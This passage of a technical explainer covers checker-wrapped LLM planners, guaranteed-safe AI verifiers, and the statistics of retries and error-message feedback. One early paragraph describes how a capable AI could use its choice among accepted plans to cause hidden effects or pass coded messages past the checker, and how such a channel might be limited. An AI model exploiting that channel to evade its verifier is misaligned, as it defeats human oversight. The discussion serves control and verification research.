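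Ibrahim guarantees that the process always halts and that the result is structurally sound "whenever the search converges". This guarantee is more careful because it states its condition, but it doesn't specify what a user receives when the search fails to converge. In two of the 37 runs, the user received a faulty specification. A complete guarantee would add that without convergence the system releases nothing and reports a failure.

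An accepted plan isn't guaranteed to be a good one either. When the van's wrapper releases the first plan that passes, three out of four released plans are B-A-C, the worse of the two feasible routes, because the planner proposes it three times as often as A-B-C. A wrapper could collect several accepted plans and pick the best, but that step is an addition to the argument.

The guarantee also doesn't ensure that all users are equally likely to get a plan. In the trip-planning task, the same system with GPT-4o found valid itineraries for 40% of all requests, but for only 6 of the 200 that involved ten cities. If a travel company used it, people with complicated trips would almost never get a plan, even though every plan it released would be valid. In a delivery business, the customers who lose out might be those in remote villages.

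Finally, if several plans pass the check, the planner chooses among them, and a capable AI could use that freedom to cause hidden effects or send a coded message. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests requiring a proof that the accepted solution is the only one. The AI could then convey at most one bit of information, by giving the answer or declining to. For the van, this would mean adding a rule that only A-B-C satisfies, such as a limit of 90 on the sum of arrival times. Few real planning problems have a single acceptable answer, so the article also proposes a weaker version that only limits how much information the choice can carry.

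### Extending the argument to AI systems at large

In 2024, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposed a similar design for powerful AI systems. The AI proposes an output rather than acting on the world directly. A verifier must then show that the output satisfies a safety specification according to a world model, a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world. In the van example, the deadlines are the specification, the map and travel times are the world model, and the checker is the verifier. The verifier's result may be a probability instead of a yes or no, such as at most a 1% chance that a machine overheats.

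Critics mostly doubt that anyone can write a good enough world model or specification. Dickson argues that a proof covers only a simplified picture of the world. Dickson's example is the lander that carried the Perseverance rover to Mars. Formal verification showed that its onboard software would run as designed, but proved nothing about the landing or what would happen if a transistor failed. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, makes a related point in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*: "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to show that the world model matches the world.

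The best reply is that a model can be correct without being exact. A model that only puts a temperature below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the temperature. Checking the van's route against a set of possible delays works the same way. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* applies this idea to machines that synthesise DNA. It argues that a virus can be shown to be unable to infect people without simulating a human body. It would be enough to show that none of the virus's proteins can get it into a human cell. This test would also block some useful gene therapies, a drawback the article accepts.

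This answers the demand for exact models, but proving that DNA cannot infect doesn't prove that it is harmless, because DNA that can't enter a cell by itself could still carry the instructions for a toxin. Hatfield-Dodds was referring to the broader requirement of proving that the DNA is safe for humans, and said this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls it "risible" to claim that such cautious models can be both sound and useful. In the van example, a model that allows for five minutes of delay leaves two good plans, but one that allows for six leaves none. For deliveries, power grids and supply chains, a model can often be both sound and useful because people have measured how much these systems vary. Another commenter asks what a sound model of human psychology would look like for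 an AI capable of manipulating people. Nobody seems to have an answer, and the article says that the approach suits neither chatbots nor problems that depend on what particular individuals do.

The proposal also includes monitoring the system while it runs and switching to a simpler backup if observations stop matching the model. The guarantee depends on the model being right, and monitoring tests whether it still is. The commenter who found the claims laughable likes monitoring, but seems mistaken in saying that a real guarantee would make it pointless. Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, for example, learned in a simulation that used three extra springs to approximate the contact between the ball and the bat's soft rubber. The approximation was good enough for the robot to beat most human players, but its error has no proven limit, so only monitoring could reveal when it had stopped being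 accurate.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) goes further and proposes agents that learn a model from experience, measure its error and correct it when it no longer matches the world. If such a model's travel times had never been wrong by more than three minutes, the van's checker could add three minutes to each one. But that margin would be based on past journeys, and a burst pipe could still delay the van by more than that.

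The critics have a stronger case on the specification. A commenter on Dickson's essay accepts that one can prove a program will never run two motors in opposite directions, but asks how to prove that it will never trigger an unknown bug in a database server elsewhere on the internet through a series of ordinary requests. That proof would need a list of every way the rest of the world could come to harm, and nobody has one. Commenters on *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* add that many outcomes could avoid catastrophe as the specification defines it and still be very bad.

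Defenders reply that a specification can simply mark out dangerous states for the system to avoid, such as an overloaded power line, without capturing everything people value. People can also read, dispute and correct a written specification, unlike the values a model picks up in training. AI tools could help by generating surprising cases that the current rules allow, much as seeing a long route might remind the dispatcher about fuel. Human review and generated cases make missing rules easier to find, but they don't show that none are left.

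The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for a British government research programme in this area, that as proof-writing scales up, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". This is more or less what Hatfield-Dodds meant by moving the problem around. Whether the move is worthwhile depends on how easy those specifications and assumptions are to inspect. Three deadlines and a road map are much easier to inspect than a neural network, but a specification that ruled out all harm to people might be no easier to inspect than the AI itself.

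The programme has also become less ambitious about controlling AI directly. It originally aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified gatekeepers. Ammann now considers timely international agreement less likely and puts the initial focus on cybersecurity. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, named a formally verified firewall as the leading candidate for a first demonstration. A firewall fits the argument because its main requirement concerns its own behaviour, and engineers can specify exactly which traffic it should let through.

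## How many retries it takes to get a valid plan

Whether a wrapper delivers a plan in time depends on the acceptance rate, the retry budget, and how strongly failures are correlated across attempts on the same instance.

### Independent attempts

Suppose the planner has acceptance rate p on some instance, and its attempts are independent, so that earlier failures don't change the odds of the next attempt. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>. The chance of getting a plan within k attempts is therefore 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>. For the van, p is 0.4:

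| Attempts allowed | Chance that all of them fail |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 21.6% |
| 5 | 7.8% |
| 10 | 0.6% |
| 14 | 0.08% |

If the wrapper could retry without limit, it would need 1/p attempts on average. This mean, m, satisfies m = 1 + (1 − p)m, because the wrapper always makes a first attempt and with probability 1 − p has to start again. The van needs 2.5 attempts on average. The mean is a poor guide to the retry budget, though, because a budget of three attempts still fails more than one time in five.

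A better way to set the budget is to choose an acceptable failure probability d and solve (1 − p)<sup>k</sup> ≤ d, which gives k ≥ ln(1/d) / ln(1/(1 − p)). When p is small, the denominator is close to p, so k is about ln(1/d)/p. With p = 0.01 and d = 0.001, the approximation gives 691 attempts and the exact formula gives 688. For the van and the same d, the approximation gives 18 and the exact formula gives 14.

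Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use these formulas in *Hard Constraints Meet Soft Generation* to show how many samples a repair step can save. As p shrinks, the error in the approximation approaches half of ln(1/d), or about 3.5 attempts here, not zero as they write. This hardly matters when the number of attempts is in the hundreds.

By this formula, going from one failure in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number of attempts. But if the acceptance rate p falls to a tenth of its value, the wrapper needs about ten times as many attempts.

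All of this assumes a feasible plan exists and the checker is right. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) point out in *The Limits of Inference Scaling through Resampling* that resampling cannot lower a checker's false-accept probability.

### Why the average acceptance rate misleads

The formulas apply to one instance at a time. Using an acceptance rate averaged over many instances can give badly wrong results.

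Suppose the planner has p = 0.9 on 90% of instances and p = 0 on the other 10%. The average is 0.81, for which the formula gives a 99.98% chance of success within five attempts. The true chance is 90%, because the planner almost always succeeds on the easy instances and never does on the hard ones. Allowing more retries would barely change this.

Calculating the failure rate from the average p underestimates the average failure rate over a mixture of instances, unless every instance has the same p or the wrapper makes only one attempt. This is because (1 − p)<sup>k</sup> is a convex function of p, meaning that its graph curves upwards.

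Each failed attempt also makes it more likely that the instance is impossible. In the same example, the chance that an instance is impossible is 53% after one failure, 92% after two and 99% after three. Attempts on the same instance are therefore correlated when its acceptance rate is unknown, even though they are independent given that rate.

For this reason, researchers working on neural routing solvers report two infeasibility rates. *Learning to Handle Complex Constraints for Vehicle Routing Problems* (2024) gives the share of all sampled routes that are infeasible and the share of instances for which no sample is feasible, with up to 1,280 samples per instance. Only the second rate measures how often the solver fails to produce a valid route for an instance, because if half of all routes are infeasible, every instance might still have plenty of feasible ones, or half the instances might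 have none.

### What repeated sampling achieves in practice

Retrying can solve far fewer problems than the average success rate suggests. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, solved competition problems from the MATH collection 27% of the time. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would solve 96% of them. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports a measured figure of 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Over 10,000 attempts per problem, the share solved at least once reached 98%, but few dispatchers could wait for that many attempts.

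In planning, as in mathematics, retries help less than the success rate of a single attempt suggests. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as End-to-end Combinatorial Optimization Solvers*, trained a language model with 7 billion parameters, LLMCoSolver, to write out solutions to seven optimisation problems directly. One of them was maximum independent set, where the aim is to pick as many points of a network as possible without picking two that share a link. LLMCoSolver gave a feasible answer 83% of the time with one output and 94% with eight samples. If attempts were independent and all instances equally hard, all eight samples would fail on about one instance in 1.4 million, rather than the 6% observed.

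The comparison is a little rough. The single output came from decoding at temperature zero and the eight came from random sampling, so 83% may not be the acceptance rate of one random sample. The paper also reports the best of three runs. But the shortfall is far too large for these details to explain, and it appears again in a separate test on larger instances, with 70 to 100 points or customers:

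| Samples | Independent set: measured | If attempts were independent | Vehicle routing: measured | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 52% | 72% | 72% |
| 2 | 57% | 77% | 91% | 92% |
| 4 | 68% | 95% | 97% | 99% |
| 8 | 75% | 99.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 64 | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The simple formula works well for vehicle routing, where each van has a limited capacity. It fails completely for independent sets, even with the same model and training, because the planner keeps making mistakes on certain networks. Those networks all have valid solutions, since any single point is an independent set.

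One likely cause is that training gives the planner a consistent bias, so it tends to repeat the same kind of error when it retries. Jiang and colleagues first trained a model to imitate good solutions. They found that many of its infeasible answers broke a constraint only slightly in favour of a better score, much as the van's planner favours the short but late C-A-B. A second stage of training, which rewarded feasibility, raised the share of single outputs that were feasible from 59% to 80% on vehicle routing, but only from 80% to 83% on independent sets.

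Newer models also fail some tasks even after many retries. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) compared two versions of Qwen-3.8-27b, before and after extra training, on 507 office tasks such as handling bookings and insurance. The average success rate on one attempt was 52% before the training and 61% after. If all the tasks were equally hard, at least 20 attempts at each would leave essentially none unsolved, but neither version ever solved 35 of them. Retries also narrowed the gap between the versions, which was no longer statistically significant by five attempts. This suggests that the training mostly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve.

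### How a spread of difficulty slows the gains

Predicting the effect of retries requires knowing how acceptance rates vary across instances. A common model of this variation is the beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and has two parameters, α and β. Its density at acceptance rate p is proportional to p<sup>α−1</sup>(1 − p)<sup>β−1</sup>, and its mean is α/(α + β). A smaller α puts more instances close to p = 0. The beta-binomial model draws each instance's acceptance rate from this distribution and treats attempts on that instance as independent given that rate.

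The easiest case is α = β = 1, where all acceptance rates are equally common. The first attempt passes half the time. The instances that failed tend to be harder ones, so the second attempt passes only a third of the time, the next one a quarter, and so on. The chance that k attempts all fail is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × k/(k + 1) = 1/(k + 1).

In the mixture, 9% of instances still have no valid plan after ten attempts. If every instance had p = 0.5, that share would be 0.1%. Reaching 0.1% in the mixture takes 999 attempts.

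In general, an instance that has failed j times passes on the next attempt with probability α/(α + β + j). Multiplying the failure probabilities together shows that, for large k, the share of instances still without a plan after k attempts is proportional to k<sup>−α</sup>. This power law falls much more slowly than the exponential for a single instance. Halving this share takes 2<sup>1/α</sup> times as many attempts.

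For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a beta distribution with α = 0.33 and β = 0.89 matches both the measured average success rate of 27% per attempt and the measured 61% within ten attempts. With this α, halving the failures takes about eight times as many attempts, so the model would need roughly 8,000 attempts to reach the 96% that the simple formula predicts after ten. The beta distribution is somewhat too pessimistic, since the measured curve reached 98% by the end, but it is far closer to the measurements than the simple formula.

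Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) proved in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that the power law doesn't require a beta distribution. Under mild conditions, the average failure rate follows a power law with exponent b exactly when the density of success rates p near zero behaves like p<sup>b−1</sup>. Roughly, the instances still unsolved after k attempts are those with p below about 1/k, so the failure rate depends on how many of these there are. They checked this on older models solving 128 MATH problems. The failure rate fell exponentially on each problem, while the average over all problems followed a power law.

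They also found an exception that fits the theory. In tests of how many attempts it takes to get a model to answer a harmful request, one model answered every request within the sampling budget. It had no long tail of near-impossible requests, and as attempts increased, its results improved faster than any power law. LLMCoSolver's results on vehicle routing look similar.

If the failure rate falls as a power law, enough retries will still bring it down to any target above zero. But if p is exactly zero for some instances, the failure rate levels off at their share of all instances, however many retries are allowed. A short test can't distinguish these two cases. With five attempts, an instance with p = 0.001 will almost always show no successes, just like one with p = 0. With 5,000 attempts, the instance with p = 0.001 would have a 99% chance of at least one success.

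Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, proved that if an evaluation makes n attempts per task, pooled counts of successes determine the average failure rate for up to n attempts, but in general not for more, however many tasks are tested. Using the data with 10,000 attempts per problem, they calculated the range of failure rates at 1,000 attempts that would be consistent with results from only 16 attempts per problem. The highest rate in that range was between 1.5 and more than 2,600 times the lowest, depending on the model and problem set.

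*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) produces a single forecast by assuming that success rates across problems follow a beta distribution, fitting that distribution to a small sample and averaging over it. The forecast is only as good as the assumption. On a set of 127 school mathematics problems, Singh and Singh found that a beta-binomial forecast understated the remaining failures by a factor of at least 85 in one version of the analysis. The model had solved every problem more than 20% of the time except one, which it had solved 13 times in 10,000 attempts. A smooth curve fitted to the whole set leaves almost no room for a single very hard problem. A delivery company would have the same problem if one depot were much harder to plan for than the rest.

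### Temperature and evenly spaced samples

Retries help only if the planner can propose a different plan. At temperature zero, apart from the rounding effects described earlier, a plain retry returns the same plan. For the van, this is C-A-B, which fails the check, so the acceptance rate drops from 0.4 to 0 and a thousand attempts are no more likely to succeed than one.

If the plan a planner produces at temperature zero is feasible, no retries are needed. A sensible compromise is to make the first attempt at temperature zero and sample randomly on any retries.

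Raising the temperature makes the probabilities more even. At temperature T, each option's probability becomes proportional to its original value raised to the power 1/T. If we apply this to whole plans for simplicity, T = 2 lowers the chance of C-A-B from 50% to 37% and raises the van's acceptance rate from 40% to 46%. But on another instance, where the planner proposes one feasible plan 90% of the time and ten infeasible ones 1% of the time each, T = 2 lowers the acceptance rate from 90% to 49%.

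Raising the temperature hurts long plans most because a real model applies it at every step. If this increases the chance of a mistake from 1% to 5% per stop, the chance of completing twenty stops without a mistake falls from 82% to 36%.

Some settings restrict the choice instead. Jiang and colleagues drew their eight samples with "top-p" sampling at 0.7, which keeps only the most probable options, adding them in order until their total probability reaches 70%. For the van's first stop, the planner chooses C half the time, B 30% and A 20%. Top-p sampling would keep C and B and drop A, so the planner could never propose the better of the two feasible routes, A-B-C. If every feasible plan for an instance started with a step that top-p sampling drops, the acceptance rate would be zero. This may explain some of the persistent failures on independent sets, though they didn't test this.

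Arithmetic sampling makes a group of samples more varied without changing the distribution of any single sample. The possible plans can be thought of as segments laid end to end on a line from 0 to 1, each as wide as its probability. Ordinary sampling picks points on the line independently, so several may land on the same plan. Arithmetic sampling picks one random starting point and spaces the others evenly from it, wrapping round at the end, so the group covers the line better.

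On the van's line, A-B-C runs from 0 to 0.1, A-C-B from 0.1 to 0.2, B-A-C from 0.2 to 0.5 and C-A-B from 0.5 to 1. Three independent samples all fail 21.6% of the time, while three evenly spaced ones all fail 10% of the time. Four evenly spaced samples can never all fail, because they are 0.25 apart and at least one must land on B-A-C, which is valid and 0.3 wide. Four independent samples all fail 13% of the time.

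*Improving the Diversity of LLM Outputs without a Trade-off* (Sato, 2026) proves that if an output has probability P, then 1/P evenly spaced samples, rounded up, are certain to include it. No number of independent samples can guarantee this. A random planner can therefore be guaranteed to produce a feasible plan, but only if we know a lower limit on the probability of some feasible plan. If the only feasible plan has a probability of one in a million, the guarantee takes a million samples.

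When Sato had small models give three answers to everyday questions that have many good answers, even spacing produced a modest gain, covering about 2 to 4 percentage points more of the answers people give. Raising the temperature also makes answers more varied but generally makes them worse, which even spacing avoids. Even spacing requires control over the random numbers inside the sampling code, which users of hosted models usually don't have.

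If only the sampling changes on a retry, the planner still gets the same instance in the same form. Other designs change the input by reordering it or adding the checker's error messages.

### Adding a second planner

A wrapper can also send some attempts to another planner, as the recovery block does with its alternates. This can work well even if the second planner is worse on average. The planner that has p = 0.9 on 90% of instances and p = 0 on the rest leaves 10% of instances without a plan after six attempts. Suppose a second planner has p = 0.3 on every instance. Three attempts with each leave only 3.5% without a plan, because the second planner solves about two thirds of the instances that the first never could. If the second planner also had p = 0 on those instances, 10% would still be left without a plan.

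The benefit of a second planner therefore depends on how well it does on the instances where the first fails, and different language models tend to fail on the same ones. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B, another small model from 2024, Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between their success rates on individual MATH problems. Each model had a success rate below 5% on the same 38 of the 128 problems. Splitting the attempts between the two models added 1.6 percentage points to the share of problems solved, but would have added 5 points if their failures were independent.

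Using more systems doesn't remove the overlap in failures either. Iyengar examined the results of 175 systems on 500 software problems from a widely used benchmark and found 26 that no system had solved. A planner that works differently, such as a conventional solver, seems more likely than another language model with similar training to fail on different instances. An engineer can check this before buying anything by running the second planner only on instances where the first has used up its budget.

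### When to cut an attempt short

So far every attempt has counted the same, but some take much longer than others. A language model might produce a route in ten seconds or reason for ten minutes, and a wrapper with a deadline needs a rule for when to abandon an attempt and start again.

Computer scientists studied this problem for randomised search long before language models. Suppose an algorithm finds a valid plan in one minute half the time, and otherwise takes 100 minutes. Without restarts, it takes 50.5 minutes on average. If the wrapper stops each attempt after one minute and restarts with new random choices, the average falls to two minutes. With a fixed cutoff, the mean time is the average length of an attempt, including those cut short, divided by the probability that an attempt produces a valid plan by the cutoff.

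The best cutoff depends on the distribution of running times, which is usually unknown. *Optimal Speedup of Las Vegas Algorithms* (Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman, 1993) gives a schedule that doesn't require knowing it. The cutoffs, in any unit of time, are 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Most runs are short, with an occasional longer one in case the short ones are too short to succeed. The paper proves that the expected time is within a logarithmic factor of the best achievable when the distribution is known, and that no other schedule can improve on this by more than a constant factor for every distribution.

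The theorem applies to algorithms that are always right when they finish. A language model can also finish with an infeasible plan, so its acceptance rate depends on the cutoff in a more complicated way. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) gives an example in which the same model tried one mathematics question three times. It answered correctly after 1,478 tokens (pieces of text), answered wrongly after 3,032, and reached the 4,096-token limit without finishing. A limit of 2,000 tokens would have kept the correct answer and cut the total number of tokens by more than a third.

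The method predicts the chances of a right, wrong or unfinished answer at each limit, and uses these predictions to choose a model and a limit before starting. With hypothetical prices, its average cost was 53% lower than that of a strong alternative, and its success rate was 96.4% compared with 97.3%. For a planning wrapper, the unfinished attempts are the most useful to track. If many attempts on large instances stop at the limit, the wrapper may need fewer, longer attempts.

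### Sharing the budget between instances

A dispatcher routing a hundred vans can allow more attempts for some than for others. Suppose the probability p that an attempt gives a valid plan is 0.9 for 90 of the vans and 0.05 for the other ten, and the budget is 500 attempts in total. If each van is allowed five attempts, about eight of the ten hard cases end without a plan. But the easy cases need only about 100 attempts in total, because the wrapper stops as soon as a plan passes. If the remaining 400 go to the hard cases, each gets about 40, and on average only one or two end without a plan.

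If the hard instances had p = 0, all 400 extra attempts would be wasted. In Iyengar's tests on programming contest problems, stopping at the first accepted program saved 5% to 25% of the budget with little effect on success. Using the saved budget on unsolved problems, and choosing which model to try next, raised the success rate by 0.56 percentage points on average, and from 15.3% to 16.0% at the largest budget. The gain was small mainly because, for most of the problems, no model ever found a solution.

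A pooled budget therefore needs a rule for when to give up on an instance. Under the beta-binomial model, an instance that has failed j times passes on the next attempt with probability α/(α + β + j). The wrapper can always make its next attempt on the instance with the highest probability, and call the fallback when that probability drops below a set level. With α and β fitted to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the probability is 27% on the first attempt and about 3% after ten failures.

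Agreement between samples is a poor reason to stop sampling before checking the plans. Liu and colleagues stop early when the same solution recurs, but they repair every sample first, so all the candidates are feasible and agreement only concerns quality. Without the repair, the van's planner would produce the most agreement on C-A-B.

The benefit of pooling is also easy to overestimate, because an instance can look hard through bad luck and then seem to improve when it gets more attempts. *When Does Reallocating a Sampling Budget Pay?* (2026), a study of neural routing solvers, avoids this by splitting the 1,000 samples it stores for each instance. It measures difficulty on the first 200 and the effect of extra samples on the other 800.

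### What a test can promise about delivery

Because it is hard to know how much acceptance rates vary between instances, the most dependable way to measure how often the wrapper delivers an accepted plan is to test it as a whole. An engineer fixes the retry budget, runs the wrapper once on each of n instances, and counts the runs that end without an accepted plan.

Suppose there are no failures in n instances. If the true failure rate were f, the chance of this result would be (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>. Setting that equal to 5% gives f = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>, which is about 3/n because ln 20 is about 3. The engineer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. After 300 instances without a failure, this limit is 1%. If one of the 300 fails, it rises to about 1.6%. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 takes 30,000 instances without a failure.

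This calculation doesn't assume anything about how difficulty varies or whether retries are independent, because it counts each instance once, however many attempts the wrapper made. It does assume that the instances are independent of each other, so 30 instances run ten times each don't count as 300. In a simulation by Milletarì and Kundu of 20 tasks run 20 times each, treating the 400 runs as separate tasks gave a margin of error about a third of its proper size.

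If the engineer repairs the wrapper after a failure, repeating the test on the same instances doesn't count either, because the repair may work only for those. The new test needs new instances.

The limit on the failure rate also holds for larger retry budgets, since extra attempts can only turn failures into successes. Singh and Singh use the same reasoning to bound the failure rate for more attempts than were tested. A company that tests with five attempts and then cuts the budget to three has to test again.

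Most importantly, the test instances must come from the same source as the real ones. If the company tests on summer deliveries, the 1% limit doesn't apply in December, when there are more parcels and the roads are icy. Milletarì and Kundu similarly point out that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks in a benchmark.

Even with the right mix, the limit applies to the average over all instances. If one village accounts for 1% of deliveries, the wrapper could fail there every day and still have about a one in twenty chance of passing a test on 300 instances. If the company wants to promise the village the same 1% limit, it has to test 300 instances from that village.

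## Retrying with the checker's error messages

A blind retry gives the planner the same input again, while an informed retry adds a description of what went wrong. For example, after the checker rejects C-A-B, the wrapper can send the instance again with the failed route and the message "the van reaches B at minute 40, but the deadline is minute 30". A plan still has to pass the checker before the wrapper releases it, so error messages affect only the delivery guarantee.

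With messages, each attempt depends on the failure before it, so the formula (1 − p)<sup>k</sup> no longer gives the chance that k attempts all fail. This dependence can make success more or less likely. Suppose the van's planner responds to a late-customer message by swapping that customer with the first stop. Half the time it starts with C-A-B, which reaches B late, and the swap gives B-A-C, which passes. But one time in ten it starts with A-C-B, and the swap gives B-C-A, which reaches B on time and A 30 minutes late. The next swap brings back A-C-B, and the loop alternates between these two routes until the budget runs out.

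| Attempts allowed | Success with blind retries | Success with messages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 64% | 90% |
| 3 | 78% | 90% |
| 5 | 92% | 90% |
| 10 | 99.4% | 90% |

Messages are much better than blind retries when the budget is two or three attempts, and slightly worse when it is five or more.

### The LLM-Modulo experiments

In 2024, Gundawar and colleagues tested retries with error messages on four scheduling tasks, using three language models. Three tasks came from Natural Plan. The fourth, TravelPlanner, requires a day-by-day itinerary with flights, meals and rooms. After each rejection, the wrapper sent the model the original request, its latest plan and a list of faults. One list included a room in Myrtle Beach that broke the minimum-stay rule and a breakfast on day 3 that did not appear in the data. The loop ran for at most ten rounds, at temperature zero.

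| Task | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner (180 requests) | 2.8% → 15.0% | 8.3% → 23.9% | 4.4% → 25.0% |
| Trip planning (1,600) | 6.2% → 12.1% | 3.4% → 40.0% | 39.4% → 47.0% |
| Meeting planning (1,000) | 32.8% → 51.9% | 49.1% → 59.8% | 57.1% → 69.5% |
| Calendar scheduling (1,000) | 36.9% → 61.6% | 56.1% → 83.3% | 72.9% → 88.8% |

The first figure in each cell is the share of instances solved in one attempt, and the second is the share solved by the loop. Every model improved on every task. But at temperature zero, a blind retry would mostly have returned the same rejected plan. The table therefore shows that ten rounds with error messages beat a single attempt, but not whether they beat ten random samples.

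Gundawar and colleagues then varied the retry loop, mostly on calendar scheduling with GPT-4o-mini. When they replaced the list of faults with "This time doesn't work. Come up with an alternative schedule", the model did consistently worse. Reporting only the first fault worked about as well as reporting them all.

They also kept earlier failed answers in the prompt, over 50 rounds. Keeping more of them helped, up to about ten. Adding the faults of each answer made no significant difference, and listing only the distinct answers made the results worse. The list may have helped by elimination, since the answer to a calendar problem is a single meeting time and a working day has a limited number of them. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, avoided such tasks because anyone can solve a multiple-choice problem with n options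 in n attempts by never repeating an answer.

Another variation deleted rejected options from the prompt. For example, if the model chose a Los Angeles studio with a seven-night minimum for a five-night stay, the wrapper removed the studio from the data so the model could not choose it again. On TravelPlanner, this raised GPT-4o's score from 21.1% to 36.1%, but GPT-4o-mini's only from 12.2% to 12.7%. The same GPT-4o loop had scored 23.9% in the main experiment, so scores can vary by almost three points between runs. GPT-4o's gain of 15 points is well beyond that variation, but GPT-4o-mini's gain of half a point is within it.

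Deleting an option is safe only if no feasible plan uses it. Deleting the studio is safe because it could never fit a five-night stay. For the van, the wrapper could safely rule out visiting C first, because every route that starts at C reaches B too late. But if it ruled out visiting A first because A-C-B failed, it would also lose A-B-C, the best route.

Finally, they asked for several plans in each round and followed up on every rejected one. GPT-4o-mini then solved 87.4% of the calendar problems within ten rounds, compared with 61.6% for the standard loop. This version made many more attempts, which alone could explain the gain.

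Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, tested OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, in the same kind of loop. On TravelPlanner, its success rate rose from 10% to 65% over ten rounds, while the cost rose from $68 to $432. Its success rate rose from 24% to 98% in seven rounds on hard block-stacking problems, but only from 4% to 15.5% in four rounds on trips to ten cities. The researchers could not tell how the model used the error messages because OpenAI hid its reasoning. The model also ran at temperature 1, so every round was a new random sample. If every travel request had been equally hard, ten attempts without error messages, each with a 10% chance of success, would also have solved 65% of them. Real requests differ in difficulty, so the messages may have helped, but these figures are not enough to establish that.

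Cheap models with many retries can also do as well as expensive ones. GPT-4o-mini solved 97% of the calendar problems in 50 rounds for $2.48, while o1-mini solved 94% in a single attempt for $2.70.

### Newer systems on the same tasks

TravelPlanner scores have risen since 2024, but the newer systems work differently. *ATLAS* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one language-model agent searches for flights and rooms, another lists the constraints, a third writes the plan and a fourth checks it. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the system solved 44.4% of the 180 validation requests and 35.0% of the 1,000 test requests. This version of the task is harder than the one in the LLM-Modulo experiments, where the prompt contained all the travel data and the critics used the benchmark's own evaluation code.

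ATLAS delivered a plan for every request, but 100 of its 180 validation plans broke at least one rule. Its checker is a language model, and the system releases a plan whether or not the checker approves it, so there is no guarantee that a released plan meets the constraints. One round of checking raised the share of requests solved from 20.6% to 29.4%, and the share levelled off at about 31% after three rounds. The planner often lacked information that checking could not supply, such as a room that allowed children. Adding an agent that diagnosed what was missing and sent the system back to search raised the share to 44.4%.

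*State-Centric Decision Process* (Jeong, Masukawa and colleagues, 2026) reports 65.6% on TravelPlanner with GPT-4o and 61.7% with the small Gemini 3.1 flash-lite. Its system turns each requirement into a separate condition and checks that it is met before moving on. If an action fails, the system tries another for the same condition, and it rewrites the rest of the plan only after repeated failures. GPT-4o scored 23.9% in the LLM-Modulo loop, but error messages account for little of the difference. At each step, the new system shows the model only options that already satisfy the constraints, which is closer to masking than to retrying.

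In classical planning, *Towards Reliable and Robust LLM Planning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used VAL and a second program that estimates which goal a plan is heading for. It turned both programs' findings into instructions for the model, for up to five rounds. On block-stacking problems, GPT-4o's score rose from 35.5% to 69.5%, and DeepSeek-R1's from 99.1% to 100%. When the names of the actions and facts were replaced with arbitrary symbols, DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 43.3% to 65.5%, but GPT-4o's rose only from 0% to 3.8%.

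The messages account for only part of GPT-4o's gain. The loop also described the problem in plain English, and in a separate comparison GPT-4o reached 55% with that description and no messages. Adding feedback raised this by 14.5 points. That increase includes the benefit of up to five extra attempts, which can't be separated out because Zhang and colleagues did not compare their loop with retries without messages.

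### Faults that hide behind other faults

An error message can only help with the faults it mentions. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (Verma, 2026) examined this in a simpler setting than planning. Language models answered questions in three steps, and the output of each step had to fit a schema, which lists the required fields and the rules for each one, such as a maximum length. An ordinary program validated the output. After a failure, the code around the model added the error to the conversation and allowed up to three retries.

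Verma tested nine OpenAI and Anthropic models in August 2026, with 3,997 attempts across 973 runs. About 28% of the attempts (1,126) failed, but 948 runs finished all three steps. Seven of the models finished every run. Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 produced 878 of the failed attempts and 24 of the 25 unfinished runs.

All 475 of Haiku's first attempts failed because the prompt asked for plain JSON and the model wrapped its output in a code fence, a row of backtick characters that marks code in a chat window. The validator returned a parsing error. On the second attempt, 240 outputs passed. By the third, the code fences had disappeared, and every remaining failure came from a field that exceeded its length limit. Retries repaired 451 of the 475 failures, and the other 24 ran out of attempts.

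In each of those 24 cases, the same field was too long on every attempt. The validator stopped at the code fence in the first output, so its first message did not mention the length. In 23 cases the second output also had a code fence, and the model received the length error only once, just before its final attempt. In the other case it received the error twice.

A checker that runs its tests in order and stops at the first fault reports only one fault per attempt. If a plan has four faults and the planner fixes only the one reported each time, it needs four retries, so a budget of three is too small even if the planner makes every requested fix. Li's eight-pass validator for satellite networks could have the same problem if it reported only the first pass that failed. The LLM-Modulo loop has a milder version of the problem because it checks the format before anything else.

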